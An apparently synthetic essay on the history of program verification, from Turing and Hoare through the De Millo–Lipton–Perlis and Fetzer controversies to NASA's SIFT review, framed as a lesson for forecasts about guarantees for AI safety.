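# The record of program verification and what it implies for forecasts of AI safety research

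## What a program proof establishes and what its founders promised

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove, with mathematical logic, that software or hardware does what its specification says. Testing checks a program on only a sample of inputs, while a proof, if someone can find one, covers every input. The idea dates from 1949, and in the 1960s and early 1970s several leading computer scientists expected proof to replace much of testing, one of them by the end of the 1970s. This did not happen for most software, although proof did become routine in a few narrow fields. Some researchers now hope for similar guarantees for advanced AI systems, which makes the older forecasts and their outcomes relevant today.

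A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. The implementation is the program itself. A proof about the program also requires a formal model, a mathematical description of the programming language and the machine, including details such as how the machine adds two numbers. Formal verification means proving by logic that a model of the system satisfies the specification. The pioneers wrote their proofs by hand, but their successors mostly use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL. A small component of the proof assistant, called the proof checker kernel, accepts or rejects every step.

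Even a valid proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, listed what can still go wrong. The machine may break down, or its manual may describe it wrongly. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, or the program that checks the proof may contain an error. The specification may not describe what the customer wanted. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists only the specification and the proof checker, because compilers with their own correctness proofs now exist. Its list omits the hardware, which McCarthy was right to include.

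### The Hoare triple and the loop invariant

The standard notation goes back to Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a program C and a postcondition Q. It means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare wrote it P{Q}R, with the program in the middle; the braces moved later.)

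His example divides x by y using nothing but subtraction and counting. All the numbers are whole and none is negative. The program leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) starts at (17, 0) and then becomes (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), where the loop stops. The equation x = r + y × q holds throughout, so 17 = 12 + 5 × 1, 17 = 7 + 5 × 2, and so on. A condition that is true before the loop and after each pass is called a loop invariant.

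The proof has three steps, however many times the loop runs. Before the loop, r is x and q is 0, so the invariant x = r + y × q holds. Next, if the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, it also holds afterward, because the new remainder is r − y, the new quotient is 1 + q, and (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q, which was already equal to x. Finally, the loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y, which is what division with remainder means.

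Hoare turned this reasoning into rules that a machine could check. The rule for loops says that if {I and B} C {I} holds, then so does {I} while B do C {I and not B}, where I is the invariant, B is the loop condition and C is the loop body. The rule for assignment works backwards. The condition that must hold before `q := 1 + q` is the condition wanted afterwards, with every q replaced by 1 + q. Hoare's formal proof of the division program takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

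The triple does not guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever, and the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Robert Floyd, whose 1967 method for flowcharts Hoare had adapted, did address termination. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces Floyd's division example, which requires y to be greater than 0 and attaches to each step a quantity that must keep shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

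### Binary search and the model gap

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. The invariant is that the item, if present, lies between positions `low` and `high`. Each pass computes a midpoint as (low + high) / 2. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's version and his own, in the standard Java library, had the same bug.

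The textbook proof treats numbers as unbounded, in which case the midpoint always lies between `low` and `high`. A 32-bit integer in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` and `high` are both 1,100,000,000, their sum should be 2,200,000,000, but the machine wraps it round to −2,094,967,296, and half of that is −1,047,483,648. No list has an entry at that position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C the result is unpredictable. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable when Bentley wrote, and it was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Computing the midpoint as `low + (high − low) / 2` removes the fault.

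This is a model gap, a difference between the formal model used in the proof and the running system. *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions a long argument over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type, though the answer hardly matters to someone whose program crashed. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that it must also be tested, but his example supports that view poorly, because Bentley's tests and years of use also failed to reveal the bug.

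Hoare had described the remedy in 1969. He noted that a machine may treat an overflowing sum in three ways: stop, return the largest number it can hold, or wrap round. His basic axioms of arithmetic held for all three, and a proof that depended on one of them had to state it as a precondition. If Bentley's proof had assumed wrap-round arithmetic, the step placing the midpoint between `low` and `high` would have failed, revealing the faulty line. A more detailed model closes this particular gap but makes the proof longer.

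Programs that act on the outside world are harder to verify. McCarthy's example was a program that clears aircraft to land. One can specify how its instructions depend on the signals it receives, and whether the program meets that specification is a purely mathematical question. But the airport wants the aircraft to land safely, and proving that they will requires assumptions about the sensors, the radio links, the obedience of pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. McCarthy thought a proof was possible given a mathematical theory of all these, which would make verification a branch of applied mathematics like any other. The conclusion would then be only as reliable as that theory, including its assumptions about how pilots behave.

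### Sorting and the specification gap

A valid proof can also establish the wrong thing. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two entries out of order. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can satisfy it by returning a list of zeros. The usual fix is to require that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times.

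The specification gap is the difference between what someone specified and what people wanted. No proof checker can detect it, since the checker compares the program only with the specification it receives. As a partial defence, McCarthy suggested redundant specifications, which state what is wanted in several ways in the hope that a mistake in one conflicts with another. The problem is mild for sorting, because the right specification fits on a line and everyone agrees on it. The forecasts depend heavily on how often that is true of the programs people care about.

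### Turing and McCarthy

Of the founders, Alan Turing promised the least. In a talk at Cambridge in June 1949, which Leroy reproduces, he asked how one person could check a large routine written by another. He compared this to checking a long addition, which is much easier if the adder has written down the total of each column. He proposed that the programmer likewise write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that the checker can verify them one at a time and in any order. He also asked for a quantity that keeps decreasing as the machine runs, to show that it eventually stops. His example computed factorials by repeated addition. Wiedijk (2016) says in *A large routine* that Turing already had the main concepts of present-day program verification.

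Turing's example also had a model gap. The result had to be less than 2^40 to fit in the machine's store, and the factorial of 15 already exceeds that limit. Turing acknowledged that "this condition has been ignored". Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives a version for Why3, a modern verification tool, that also uses unbounded integers.

McCarthy, who had set out a theory of computation at a conference in May 1961, was the first to forecast that proof would replace debugging. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (McCarthy, 1996, the reissue of a 1962 congress paper), he claimed, without setting a date, that it should be possible "almost to eliminate debugging". Programmers would prove that a program met its specification, and a computer would check the proof. His one condition was that programmers would need formal systems in which proofs were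 easy to write, since logicians had designed theirs for proving theorems about the systems themselves. He saw a "good prospect" of this because a computer can do more work in checking each step than a person will tolerate, so the steps could be larger.

In July 1970, McCarthy (1970) asked NASA, in *Proposal for Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation*, for $33,500 to fund the first year of a three-year project to bring program proof "to the point of practical application". He argued partly that the informal arguments programmers have in mind as they write are "never deep", so it should not be hard to express them formally. He also expected specifications to be usually much shorter and clearer than the programs, given a good notation, though he listed the lack of a convenient one among the obstacles. He hoped that customers would one day refuse to buy any program that came without a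 proof of correctness.

*Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy 1973), the final report on the contract, covers December 1970 to April 1973. It describes a good deal of theory and several working tools. One tool took Pascal programs with assertions attached to their loops and generated the statements that someone would have to prove. Another was LCF, Robin Milner's proof system, from which the proof assistant Isabelle descends. But the projects meant to bring the work together were "still to a large extent unfinished", and serious attempts on real programs were only beginning. NASA did not get a practical replacement for debugging in three years. It did help pay for an ancestor of the tools that made later successes possible, though the proposal had not offered this as the main benefit.

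### Hoare's more careful forecast

In his 1969 paper, Hoare made large claims for program proofs but qualified them carefully. He argued that proofs would help with reliability, documentation and moving programs between machines. Testing, he wrote, often took more than half of a project's time, and the damage from an error in some programs, such as those in a spacecraft or an aeroplane, could be almost incalculable. Once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, he wrote, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

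The claims came with reservations. Proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques arrived, and even then would "not be easy". For the time being, the work would be hard even for very able programmers and might suit only simple designs. The advantages would "eventually" outweigh the difficulties. This forecast is difficult to refute because it has no date, but it was at least broadly right about what was missing. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled having expected no widespread industrial use before he retired, which he did in 1999.

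He was too optimistic on some details. His rules left out several features, including arrays, files, subroutines and parallel execution, and he saw no great difficulty in adding them if the programming language stayed simple. Parallel programs in particular later needed new mathematics.

### Dijkstra's forecast and the position in 1980

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the boldest forecast in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), his Turing Award lecture. He said that "well before the seventies have run to completion" programmers would be able to build the kind of systems that then strained their abilities, with a few percent of the man-years those systems then took, and that the results would be "virtually free of bugs". He thought the two improvements would come together, because debugging accounted for much of the cost and programmers who did not introduce bugs would avoid it.

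Dijkstra called this "one of the possible futures" and named three conditions for it. First, people had to recognise the need for the change. He thought they had done so since a 1968 conference in Garmisch, where the profession openly admitted a software crisis. Second, the economic need had to be strong. Manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold in the next decade, and he argued that society would not keep paying the old price for software to run on cheap machines. Third, the change had to be technically feasible, and he gave six arguments that it was.

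Two of them followed from a proposal that programmers write only "intellectually manageable" programs, with a clear structure and a stated invariant for every loop. This would make their choices easier and leave far fewer possible solutions. Next, programmers should develop program and proof together, first asking what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it. Abstraction could keep the effort roughly proportional to a program's length, though others feared it grew with the square of that length. Simpler programming languages would help people think. Lastly, he believed that people can solve well only problems that divide neatly into parts, though he conceded that evidence for this was hard to collect.

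Dijkstra relied on the programmer's discipline, unlike McCarthy, who counted on machines to check the work. He did so because enforcing some of his rules seemed to need an automatic theorem prover, and he did not know whether one could exist. A more serious weakness in his forecast about cost is that none of the six arguments rested on figures from a large project. In the one experiment he described, volunteers missed the elegant solution to a small problem.

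The forecast about bugs failed. McCarthy (1981), in a July draft, reported much progress but wrote that neither automatic verification nor interactive computer-checked verification "has come into practical use". This is not quite conclusive, because Dijkstra had in mind proofs by careful people as well as by machine. But McCarthy remarked in 1989 that the world would be much better off if programs usually failed because of machine faults, which implies that errors in the programs were still the usual cause almost a decade after Dijkstra's deadline.

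Dijkstra's forecast about cost is harder to score. The blog Wordyard (2006) judged that his first prediction "essentially came true" and treated the promise of bug-free systems separately. A proper test would need man-year figures for comparable systems in 1972 and 1980. Dijkstra expected the saving to come from eliminating debugging, but the bugs remained, so any saving by 1980 probably had other causes. It seems fair to count the forecast as clearly wrong on reliability and unproven on cost.

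A defender could reply that the idea was never tested, because programmers never confined themselves to manageable programs. This has some merit, since Dijkstra expected resistance from universities and from users attached to their old programs. But he was describing what might happen within eight years, and that depended partly on whether people would adopt his discipline. He declared the two conditions about demand satisfied and devoted nearly all his effort to feasibility in principle. He gave much less attention to how long it would take to retrain programmers and rewrite their existing software.

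In 1989, when critics were disputing whether program proofs were possible or useful at all, McCarthy asked whether the field should give up, given that verification was not in wide commercial use "after almost 30 years". He answered no, since plenty of scientific problems had taken longer. But his forecast was more modest than in 1970, when he had imagined customers refusing to pay for any unproved program. He now expected that many contracts would require computer-aided verification of at least some of the specifications, but he did not say when.

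## The dispute over proving programs correct, 1969 to 1989

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program for laying out text, with an informal argument that it was correct. By 1975 other researchers had found seven faults in it. The episode became a standard example in a long dispute over whether proofs could make software reliable. The critics were first other computer scientists and later a philosopher.

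### Naur's text formatter

In *Programming by action clusters*, Naur (1969) proposed turning the requirements for a program into short sequences of statements and building the program from those. His example program takes a text whose words are separated by blanks or line breaks and changes where the lines break. Lines may break only where the original had a blank or a line break, and each line should hold as much as possible, up to a fixed maximum number of characters.

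The program reads one character at a time and stores the current word. When it reaches a blank or a line break, the word is complete. If the word fits on the current line, the program prints a blank and then the word. Otherwise it starts a new line and prints the word.

Burt Leavenworth pointed out in a 1970 review that the program treats the first word in the same way, so the output normally begins with an unwanted blank. In 1971 Ralph London found three more faults, one of which was that the program stopped only if it met a word too long for a line. London published a corrected version with a formal proof. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart reported three faults that London had missed. For example, the program printed a word only when it reached the blank or line break after it, so it lost the last word of any text that ended without one.

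Stephen Schach notes in his software engineering textbook that four of the seven faults would have appeared if someone had run the program on simple test data, such as the examples in Naur's paper. *On formalism in specifications* (Colyer, 2016) gives the same total but credits Goodenough and Gerhart with finding all seven.

The leading blank and the lost last word are failures of the correctness argument. Naur's specification puts blanks and line breaks between words, so it does not call for a blank before the first word or after the last, and a careful attempt at a proof would have failed at both ends of the text. The endless loop is partly due to the specification, which did not define how the program should recognise the end of the text or handle a word longer than a line.

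Goodenough and Gerhart also partly blamed the specification, and wrote a longer, more careful one. Colyer reports that Bertrand Meyer found new flaws in their version in 1985. It described the input as a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. It also required correct output up to the point of an error, but left unclear whether that point was the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer wrote a mathematical specification and used it to write a short English one. By then, the problem Naur had stated in a few lines had gone through four specifications in sixteen years.

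### Errors in other published proofs

Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz later collected similar mistakes from textbooks and research papers. Their survey, an appendix to *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976), sorts the errors into faulty specifications, faulty steps in constructing a program, and faults that remained despite a proof.

One example came from James King's work on a mechanical verifier. The program had to set a variable J to 0 if a number A was prime and to 1 if it was not. The formal specification required that if J was 0, no number from 2 to A − 1 divided A, and that if J was 1, another variable, I, divided A. A program that only sets J to 2 satisfies this specification, because neither condition then applies. A program that sets both I and J to 1 also satisfies it, since 1 divides every number. Gerhart and Yelowitz observed that the original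 proof did not use the assumption about the input. They thought a person working by hand would probably have noticed this, but that it could be missed in a machine proof that nobody inspected closely.

Several published specifications for searching a table had a similar flaw. They required the program to report a position where the table held the wanted item, but did not forbid it to change the table. A program could therefore satisfy them by writing the item into the first position and reporting success. Gerhart had made this kind of mistake herself in a proof about magic squares, which are grids of different numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification required only equal sums, so a grid of zeros satisfied it. She and Yelowitz had heard that when a professor set the problem in the same words, a student submitted a program that filled the grid with zeros.

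Other errors were in the programs. A textbook by Niklaus Wirth contained a loop that should have stopped at the first difference between two sequences. A stray "not" made it stop at the first match instead, so it treated (3, 2) and (1, 2) as identical.

Gerhart and Yelowitz did not think such errors discredited the methods. Most were minor and easy to fix, and the programs were "substantially correct". They put the blame, if any, on reviewers and readers who had missed the mistakes. They also proposed an "absurd program test", which means looking for the shortest program that satisfies a specification and checking whether it does what people want. The survey does not measure how often published proofs were wrong, because they collected errors they happened to meet in ordinary reading. It does show which kinds of error better tools could catch. A proof checker would have rejected a faulty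 proof but accepted the grid of zeros.

### Whether proofs need readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in May 1979, two years after presenting an early version at a conference. They argued that verification was "bound to fail" because its supporters had misunderstood mathematics. Alan Perlis had won the first Turing Award, so the criticism came from a leading figure in the field.

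On this account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians have examined and used it, not because they have followed a long chain of formal steps. An author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If the result survives, others restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work, and after enough of this the community regards it as true. Publication alone is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group produced another proof supporting it.

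De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs could not gain acceptance the way mathematical proofs do, because nobody would want to read them or be able to reuse them. A reader would therefore have to believe such a proof blindly or not at all.

The journal printed a batch of letters that November. Many were admiring, and one business manager called the paper the first article he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973. Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, disagreed. His letter, printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a "general election" cannot decide the matter. He compared a program that has not been shown to be correct to a conjecture. But he was willing to settle for the human standards of mathematicians, because even these were higher than the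 association's. The May issue had also carried a policy on publishing programs, which set rules for indentation and comments but did not require anyone to show that the program worked.

Lamport later explained that he had meant his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) as a plea to change that policy, but that the journal had published it as a rebuttal. He thought the 1979 paper had made some excellent observations. However, he objected that it contrasted sensible engineering without any verification with a view of verification that only naive people held, although he admitted there were quite a few of them.

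Lamport's proposal fits the theory of De Millo and colleagues quite well, since an informal correctness argument can go through all the stages they described, as Naur's argument did. But careful reading by experts was a weaker check than either side assumed. Readers took six years to find the faults in Naur's program of a few dozen lines, and a test run would have revealed several of them in minutes.

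W. D. Maurer of George Washington University sent a point-by-point reply. He told a story to answer the charge that nobody gets excited about verifications. A colleague could not prove that a program for sorting 100 numbers always finished, because its position in the list, I, moved both up and down. Maurer thought of the answer while driving home and turned back to tell him. The proof uses the quantity 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs that are out of order, whether or not they are neighbours. This quantity is never negative at the start of a pass and shrinks on every pass, so the program must finish. For instance, if the program swaps two neighbours and steps back, U and I each fall by 1, so the total falls by 1. If it swaps nothing and steps forward, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the total again falls by 1.

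De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer's story proved their point. He had kept thinking about the program, they said, because it was eleven lines long and interesting, and they had never denied that people read proofs about algorithms. They doubted that he would feel the same about a report writer deep inside a company's accounting software. This was a fair answer, but their broader prediction, that no community could develop around formal proofs because no verification would be useful for any other, has turned out to be wrong. Users of Isabelle maintain a refereed archive of machine-checked proofs that others build on, and users of Lean share a very large library of mathematics. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, who reassessed the 1979 paper after the advances in proof assistants, accepted that proof is a social activity but thought formal verification was compatible with this and should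 make collaboration easier. Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, returned to the paper in March 2025 in a post entitled *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*.

### Length and automation

De Millo and colleagues agreed with McCarthy that the reasoning in program proofs was shallow, but considered this the main problem. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so in their view nobody would have good reason to believe the message.

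Maurer compared this with compiling. Programmers had once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and at first they distrusted compilers. By 1979 they relied on compilers without reading the output. He hoped that verifiers would earn the same trust. Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier, and whether anyone should believe a verifier that had approved itself.

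Later proof assistants address most of this by giving people much less to read. A person has to understand the theorem's statement and trust the proof checker's kernel, but the machine can check the steps of the proof. The kernel is short enough for experts to study, and everyone who uses the proof assistant relies on the same one. The scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued still takes place, but it is directed at the checker and the specification. A contributor to a 2019 mailing-list discussion titled *Fetzer* agreed with them that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but was not much worried by this.

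De Millo and colleagues also doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier. They cited a mathematical result about a simple class of logical statements up to a thousand bits long. A computer that could decide every such statement would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. Maurer pointed out that this result applies only to a method that must work on all statements. No method can tell for every program whether it will stop, but people regularly prove that particular programs do. He added that a useful verifier need not be fully automatic, because the programmer can supply assertions and other guidance. Both points were correct, and most later successes came from people guiding verifiers in this way.

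The paper's firmest predictions failed. It predicted that the message would "never" read "VERIFIED" for a real program, and held that verifying any system that did a real-world task was fundamentally impossible, however high the stakes. Researchers have since completed machine-checked proofs of working compilers and operating-system kernels. Maurer, by contrast, was too hopeful. He expected a verification run to take about as long as a compilation, but that estimate did not cover the time people would need to prepare for it. He offered to prove a two-page program for writing cheques for about $10,000, and conceded that verification had moved only from impossible to "hideously expensive".

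De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the precautions that would have limited the damage. This danger would exist even if programs could be proved correct. They cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify all Euclid programs. Maurer replied that the precondition of a proof states the limits within which the program works, and that a program can check its input against them. Such a check catches only the failures that somebody thought to write down. It does not cover faults in the hardware or the specification, and a system with no error handling has no defence against those.

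### Specifications and change

The paper also argued that real specifications were nothing like those of textbook algorithms. A customer's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other without a proof. The resulting specification may be as complicated as the program. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, had more than 3,000 pay rates. The specifications of compilers and operating systems filled volumes, and nobody believed they were complete. A proof is also informative only if the specification and the program are independent, but in practice designers adjust each to fit the other.

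Maurer conceded that proof could not ensure that a specification was right, because "we have no way of proving what users want". He thought that specification errors were usually the more common kind. He said that most people in the field, himself included, had long believed proof could solve this problem, but that this view had been obsolete for at least two years. His concession was a significant retreat from McCarthy's hope of almost eliminating debugging.

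Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, cited in his letter a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff time maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Enhancements for users took 40 percent of that time, or about 19 percent of all staff time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent, or about 8 percent of all staff time. These figures suggest that a perfect proof would have saved only a modest part of the staff time spent on a program already in use, though they leave out debugging during development, which the founders expected proof to reduce.

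Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, went further and argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, which will be about as long as the original and have as many mistakes. A verifier could then show only that two encodings of the same idea agree. De Millo and colleagues, replying, added that if the specification was less prone to error than the program, there was no reason to write the program as well. But a specification can define the desired result without including a way to compute it. "The same items in ascending order" is much shorter than a fast sorting program and leaves out how to sort. Turner's objection holds for a payroll program, where the pay rules are most of the content, but fails where the difficulty is in the method. Even for payroll, two independent encodings that agree are better evidence of correctness than one encoding alone.

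This part of the paper has lasted best. In *Discussion About Proving—Again*, Lipton (2022) reduced the case to two claims, that the correctness of real systems is terribly complex and involves a great many cases, and that mathematical proof is not suited to such statements. The second claim is too strong now that machines check the cases, but the first still describes most business software, for which full proofs remain rare.

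De Millo and colleagues wrote that the specifications of real systems change daily or hourly, and that altering one line can wreck a program in unpredictable ways. They saw no reason to believe that a proof would survive such an alteration, or that anyone could assemble the proof of a large system from proofs of its parts. They also cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition.

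Maurer called the critics' claims about changing and combining proofs one of the most important fallacies in the paper. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Each proof relies only on the specifications of the subroutines that the code calls, not on how they work inside. A programmer who rewrites one subroutine without changing its specification has to redo only that proof. Maurer acknowledged that some features of programming languages interfered with this, but the principle was sound and is now standard practice. It helps less when the specification itself changes, because every proof that relied on the old version may then need repair. Hill's survey suggests that such changes were common. The critics were therefore wrong about the logic of large proofs, but they had identified a real problem in the work of repairing proofs, which is greatest for software that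 people keep modifying.

In their response to the letters, they also wrote that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification was as effective as unsystematic testing, and that the only testimony came from the verifiers themselves. This was a reasonable complaint in 1979. They could point out that nobody had verified even a business system that printed real cheques, and Maurer agreed that this was true.

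Opinions of the paper remain divided. Lipton (2019) recounts in *a polemical overreach* that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose the paper for an anthology of 46 classic papers, a colleague told him that its "polemical overreach" should disqualify it. Lewis included it anyway. The description seems accurate for the paper's claims of impossibility but less fair to its arguments about specifications and cost. Forecasters in the 1970s would have made better forecasts if they had taken those arguments seriously.

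### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In September 1988 the same journal published *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, by James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth. Fetzer argued that even a perfect proof could not establish how a running program would behave, whereas De Millo and colleagues had mostly argued that proofs of real programs were impractical.

An algorithm is an abstract object, and one can prove things about it from axioms and definitions. Fetzer called this absolute verification and accepted it as conclusive. A program running on a computer is a physical process, in which voltages in one part of a machine cause changes in another. Any proof that it will produce a certain result depends on assumptions about how the machine behaves, which only observation can support. Fetzer called this relative verification. It can apply to real machines,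 but it is never conclusive, because the evidence about the machine might be misleading or the machine might change.

For a program that doubles a number, a proof can show that an input of 2 leads to an output of 4 on an abstract machine with given rules. Whether a particular chip will print 4 tomorrow also depends on its wiring, power supply and temperature. A better description of integers would have closed the gap in the model that caused the binary search bug, but however detailed a description of the chip becomes, only evidence can show that the chip matches it.

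Fetzer's main target was Hoare. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the controversy, quotes Hoare's claim that programming is "an exact science" in that one can, in principle, find out all the consequences of running a program in any given environment from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer denied this claim, taken literally. But Hoare had not entirely overlooked the physical machine, as his 1969 caveat about the electronics shows.

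In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it. Gerhart had spent years documenting errors in published proofs. They said that no published work had promised the absolute guarantee Fetzer attacked, and that he had ignored technical papers setting out the limits of proofs. He had also wrongly claimed that assembly language, the notation closest to machine instructions, did not lend itself to verification. They added that if his argument made verification useless, it would do the same to any research that analyses programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science.

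Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared their attitude to that of religious zealots. He conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false. On the main issue, he said they had misdescribed his conclusion. He had claimed that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance, not that verification was useless. The journal's editor, Peter Denning, defended the article, which had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision. He also announced a special section on the best work in verification.

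The Buffalo bibliography lists fourteen letters from 1989 about the article. Paulson wrote one of them with his Cambridge colleagues Avra Cohn and Michael Gordon. Cohn's opposition surprised Fetzer because he admired her forthcoming paper on proofs about hardware, which he thought was sensitive to the same issues.

Some replies dismissed Fetzer's argument too quickly. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, read him as claiming that program verification is impossible and offered a short refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every real program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that one can never prove anything about a running program, but it does not show that one can prove a program meets a specification requiring a certain output, which is the kind people care about.

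The strongest reply starts by granting Fetzer's premise. A proof relative to a stated model of the machine shows that if the chip behaves as its manual describes, the program will meet its specification. Engineers rely on such conditional conclusions when they calculate the load a bridge can carry from the measured strength of steel. The condition is also much easier to test than the conclusion. Every program on a given type of chip depends on the same addition instruction, so years of use by many people provide evidence that it works, whereas a new program has no such history. And if most failures come from mistakes in programs, as McCarthy believed, a proof that rules out those mistakes is valuable even though the hardware can still break.

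Fetzer could accept nearly all of this. In an online exchange, he protested that he had "consistently maintained" that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, which was also McCarthy's position. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how many people had believed something stronger. Hoare's wording and Lamport's remark about naive proponents suggest that some had, though the ten signatories were right that careful specialists had not.

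The reply is weaker when nobody can test the model well. A chip has a manual and executes the same instructions billions of times a day, but nobody can test a theory of the pilots in McCarthy's landing example that thoroughly. Critics of proposed guarantees for AI systems raise a similar objection.

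## Military funding for verified systems: SIFT and the security kernels

While computer scientists argued about whether proofs of real programs were possible, US defence and space agencies were paying for them. NASA wanted a flight computer that would almost never fail. The Air Force wanted computers that could hold military secrets while people without security clearance used them. Testing could not give either agency enough assurance, so both turned to proof.

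### What the agencies hoped to get

NASA expected future airliners to be less stable in flight, so the crew might not be able to take over if the computer failed. It limited the chance of the flight-control system failing during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. At that rate, testers would have to run the system for about ten billion hours, more than a million years, to see one failure. NASA had funded research on fault-tolerant computers since 1972. According to its *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985), NASA concluded that the case for such reliability had to include some form of mathematical proof. It gave SRI International, a research institute in California, a contract to develop tools for proving fault-tolerant computers correct and to try them on one called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance).

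Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once, created a security problem for the military. Agencies had previously run secret jobs one after another on machines in locked vaults. With time-sharing, different users' programs were in memory together, and one might read another's secrets. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) raised the problem publicly in 1967 and estimated that a properly designed control program would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra.

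In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that the lack of secure shared computers was costing it $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997) recounts that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the study, thought that patching the holes was futile, because a team that failed to break in might only have lacked skill or imagination.

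Schell proposed a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that would check every request for data. If the kernel was correct, the rest of the operating system could not break security, so only the kernel needed a proof. In 1979 he told an Air Force audience that a kernel matching its mathematical model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

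### How SIFT's processors voted

SIFT had five to eight identical processors, each with its own clock and memory. The software ran each task on at least three of them. Each processor broadcast its result to the others, and the next task used the majority value. If three processors calculated the angle for a wing flap as 4, 4 and 9 degrees, the next task used 4. A separate task checked for processors that had failed permanently, so that the others could ignore them and take over their work, a step SRI called reconfiguration.

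The working processors could agree only if they voted on the same information at about the same time, so they compared clocks at regular intervals. A faulty processor might also send different values to different processors, and SRI's study of this led to a well-known paper on the "Byzantine Generals" problem. The main reason for wanting a proof was that voting did not protect against mistakes in the software, since every processor running a task ran the same program.

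SRI described the system at four levels. The top level required tasks to produce correct results as long as enough processors worked. The second added copies of tasks and voting on their results, and the third added the separate processors and their timing. The lowest gave preconditions and postconditions, as in a Hoare triple, for procedures written in Pascal. SRI aimed to prove that each level implied the one above it and that the Pascal code satisfied the lowest. A reader would then have to check only the short statement at the top.

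### The 1983 peer review

In July 1983 NASA gathered about twenty researchers in Atlanta to assess the work, deliberately inviting both supporters and sceptics of verification. Richard DeMillo hosted the meeting, and Susan Gerhart, Jon Bentley and DeMillo's co-author Richard Lipton took part.

Many of them arrived believing the proof was nearly finished. Two SRI researchers had written in 1982 that it was complete "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program", except for reconfiguration. The panel's consensus was that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading", though often through omission rather than falsehood.

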